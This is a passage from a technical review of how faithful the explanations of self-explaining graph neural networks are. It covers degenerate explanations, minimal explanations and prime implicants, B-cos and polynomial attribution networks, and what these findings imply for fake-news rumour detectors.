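|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100% | 59.3% | One red or one blue node |
| RBGV | DIR, keeping 1% | 98.0% | 70.2% | The violet node, or one blue node |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
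| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Common atoms |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | Common atoms |
| Short texts | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole text |
| Short texts | DIR, keeping 10% | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |
| Short texts | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |

Degenerate explanations also arose unintentionally. SMGNN highlighted the background of digit images, and DIR explained negative texts with commas and full stops. But SMGNN picked out emotional words in the short texts, and GSAT highlighted the digits in the images. A user could not tell from a model's accuracy whether its explanations were degenerate.

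GSAT's zero for the short texts is less reassuring than it looks because GSAT highlighted every word. On RBGV, one red node is a real part of the reason for a red majority, so highlighting it is not pure signalling, but this explanation doesn't show that the model has to compare all the red and blue nodes. In the run that the paper illustrates, Fid− rejected 0.9% of these explanations and the extension test rejected 58.7%.

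Earlier signs of trouble appeared in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023), which compared the explanations of four self-explaining models with random subgraphs of the same size. It used two molecular datasets and two synthetic ones, and left out two results where a model had failed to learn the task, leaving 14 combinations of model and dataset. Going by the published averages, the model's own explanation beat the random one on sufficiency in 11 of them and on necessity in only seven, often by small margins.

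The worst case was PIGNN+P on graphs containing either a house or a cycle. It classified every graph correctly, but deleting the subgraph it gave as its explanation made the verdict wrong only about 1% of the time, compared with 50% for deleting a random subgraph. PIGNN+P compares the graph with prototypes, which are typical patterns it learned in training, and then has to translate the match back into nodes and edges. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that such explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but become unfaithful during this translation.

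Prototypes also described whole classes poorly in a test in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025). On a small set of molecules, with half of the prototypes selected, a model called PGIB had a necessity score 22 percentage points below its sufficiency score, when it should have been well above it. Liu and colleagues designed the test and were promoting a rival model.

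### How small can a faithful explanation be?

Even a selector that doesn't use the green and violet trick can leave out too much. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) assumed that the classifiers in models like GSAT label every subgraph correctly, which rules out the trick. They proved that, under this assumption, the best solution is the smallest subgraph with the same label as the full graph.

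The smallest subgraph that explains a model's answer can have a faithfulness score of zero. The paper's example is a model that answers "yes" if a graph contains at least one edge. In a graph with several edges, the smallest explanation is any one of them. That edge is fully sufficient for the answer, but its necessity is zero because the answer is still "yes" when it is removed. The overall faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so it is also zero.

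This failure is milder than the green node case because the single edge is a true reason for the answer, though not the only one. The combined score does not distinguish the two cases. The explanation also doesn't reveal the model's rule. Azzolin and colleagues compare this model with one that outputs "yes" only if no node is isolated. Whenever both models output "yes", they give the same one-edge explanation.

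The same could happen in a rumour thread where every reply expresses doubt. A detector that needs only one doubtful reply and one that needs every reply to be doubtful would both classify the story as fake. Both could give the same single reply as their explanation, although the first detector is far easier to fool.

Azzolin and colleagues contrast these smallest explanations with prime implicants. A prime implicant is a part of the graph that guarantees the verdict whatever else is deleted, and none of which can be removed without losing that guarantee. The smallest explanation is also a prime implicant for models that detect whether a pattern is present, but the two can differ widely for models that compare quantities. If a detector labels a story fake when more replies doubt it than support it, and 60 doubt it while 30 support it, one doubtful reply is enough to reproduce the verdict,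 but 31 are needed to guarantee it.

An extension test that tried every combination would therefore reject any explanation of that verdict that contains fewer than 31 doubtful replies. A sentence stating the two counts would be more useful to a moderator, but models whose explanations are subgraphs cannot produce one.

Theory about post hoc explainers has taken a different route, by limiting how wrong an explanation can be. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, consider a node $u$ and a set $\mathcal{K}$ containing it and slightly altered versions of it. They define unfaithfulness as the average difference between the model's predictions on the full input and on the part that the explanation keeps. They then prove that

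$$\text{unfaithfulness} \le \gamma\, \frac{1 + |\mathcal{K}|}{|\mathcal{K}|}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert_2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the node's internal representation when the model loses everything the explanation leaves out, and $\gamma$ limits how much the model can amplify such a change. If the omitted parts barely affect the representation, they can barely affect the prediction.

The strength of this guarantee depends on $\gamma$. With ten versions of the node and a $\Delta$ of length 0.05, the limit is 0.11 if $\gamma$ is 2 and 5.5 if $\gamma$ is 100. A limit of 5.5 guarantees nothing, because two sets of probabilities can never be more than about 1.41 apart. The bound also covers only sufficiency, so an explanation that includes the full input gets a perfect score.

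On a graph of German credit applicants, no explainer exceeded its limit, and ranking nine methods by their limits gave roughly the same order as ranking them by measured unfaithfulness (a correlation of 0.72). Agarwal and colleagues also report that random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most of their nine datasets, although an established explainer did better on the two in their main table. Most of their tests involved classifying single nodes rather than whole graphs.

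### Models whose contributions add up exactly

Two papers from 2026 propose avoiding selectors by restricting the model's calculations so that its output divides exactly into contributions from the input features.

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, which appeared in May, replace the ordinary layers of a graph network with a unit that computes

$$\lVert x \rVert\, |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B}\, \text{sgn}\big(\cos(x, \hat{w})\big).$$

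Here $x$ is the input, $\hat{w}$ is a weight vector of length one, and the cosine measures how well they align. A larger $B$ shrinks the output for poorly aligned inputs. The output can also be written as the dot product of $x$ with the weights $|\cos(x,\hat{w})|^{B-1}\,\hat{w}$. Stacking such units and summing over neighbours preserves this form, so one forward and one backward pass give every feature of every node a contribution, and these contributions add up to the model's output.

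With $B = 2$, Groß and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare the set of highest-scoring nodes with the known answer on three datasets. The chemical task is to identify which halogen atoms a ring carries and in which positions.

| Explanation from | House or cycle | Halogens on a ring | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
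| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| B-cos network | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

These improvements are large, but Groß and colleagues acknowledge that they measure plausibility. Their case for faithfulness is based on the exact sum. The restriction lowered the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.72 on one set of molecules and from 0.79 to 0.73 on another. It made no difference on a synthetic node classification task and raised the score on digits.

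An explanation can mislead even when its contributions sum exactly to the output, because the weights depend on the input. Take one unit with $B = 2$, a weight vector of (1, 0) and an input of (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, and the input-dependent weights are (0.6, 0). The first feature contributes 1.8 and the second contributes nothing. Yet setting the second feature to zero raises the output to 3, so a feature with zero contribution was lowering the output by 1.2. In a rumour detector built from such units, a reply could in principle have zero contribution and still change the verdict when deleted.

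Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, published in July, start from Integrated Gradients. For a baseline $x'$ and an actual input $x$, the exact form of that method gives feature $i$ a contribution of

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tau(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\tau.$$

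This is the Aumann–Shapley value of feature $i$, a continuous analogue of the Shapley value. Suppose a model multiplies two features, with values 2 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Each feature receives an attribution of 3, and the two attributions sum to the output of 6.

For an ordinary network, one can only approximate the integral by evaluating the gradient at many points. Feng and colleagues compute it exactly by replacing the usual activation function with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned, and removing other non-polynomial operations. Each layer then at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so a network with $L$ layers has a degree of at most $2^L$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature can integrate the gradient of this polynomial exactly using $2^{L-1}$ points. Their four-layer network needs eight points, and with eight the error fell to the level of rounding.

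The polynomial network was about as accurate as a standard one, ranging from 0.9 percentage points worse to 0.7 points better across five datasets. Feng and colleagues also report better necessity and sufficiency scores than five other explainers, but they credit the improvement to the network and the attribution method together, so the comparison does not show how much exact integration helped.

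Exact integration removes a numerical error, but the baseline must still be chosen. If the baseline is zero, a feature with a value of zero always gets a contribution of zero. On the toy thread, whose model is linear, both new methods would recover the true contributions to the mean. Layer-wise relevance propagation got those contributions wrong.

Neither method assigns credit to edges. If a detector relied on the number of shares, as some of Karn and Jensen's models seem to have done, these methods would divide that effect among the accounts that shared the story. The credits would add up exactly, but the highlighted accounts would still be the wrong answer to a moderator's question. Bi-GCN would also need new activation functions and retraining before either guarantee applied to it.

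### What this implies for rumour threads

Azzolin and colleagues tested coloured graphs, digits, molecules and short texts, so applying their findings to fake news is an inference. Propagation graphs seem to contain the nodes a signalling selector needs, since every thread has a source post and almost every thread in the usual datasets has a reply or a retweet. A selector could show the source post when it predicts "real" and any reply or retweet when it predicts "fake". Each explanation would be a single node, so the penalty would be as low as possible. If the nodes are words, the selector could use "the" and "and" in the same way.

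Such explanations would be harder to spot than a green node. A moderator who saw the source post given as the explanation for "real" and a reply as the explanation for "fake" might easily conclude that the detector uses the credibility of the source and the objections in replies.

The theorem assumes that the graph determines the label, which does not hold for news because replies do not make a story false. This probably offers little protection against false explanations, since a selector can signal whatever it predicts, right or wrong. Azzolin and colleagues use the same construction with an arbitrary classifier in their analysis of necessity tests.

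The theorem does not cover SureFact, which uses reinforcement learning to pick up to a fixed number of posts and has no penalty for each node it selects. Its classifier also receives some information from the whole article. DIR is outside the theorem too, and it produced degenerate explanations when it was limited to as little as 1% of the graph. SureFact's subgraphs are much larger, which leaves more room for real evidence, but its choice of posts could still signal the label to the classifier.

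A tester could run the extension test on SureFact by keeping the displayed posts, deleting random selections of the others and recording whether the verdict changes. The tester would have to rerun the selector each time, because passing the original subgraphs straight to the classifier would mostly reproduce the original verdict and make any explanation look sufficient. Keeping the article and source post in every sample would avoid the orphaned replies that made reply A fail. Repeating the test with random subgraphs in place of SureFact's would show how many verdicts change anyway.

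Azzolin and colleagues object to checks that train a new classifier on random subgraphs, like the one suggested earlier for SureFact, because deleting random nodes can change a graph's true label. This happens, for example, when the label depends on a count of colours. The objection is weaker for news. Deleting replies to a false story does not make the story true, so the new classifier would still learn from correct labels.
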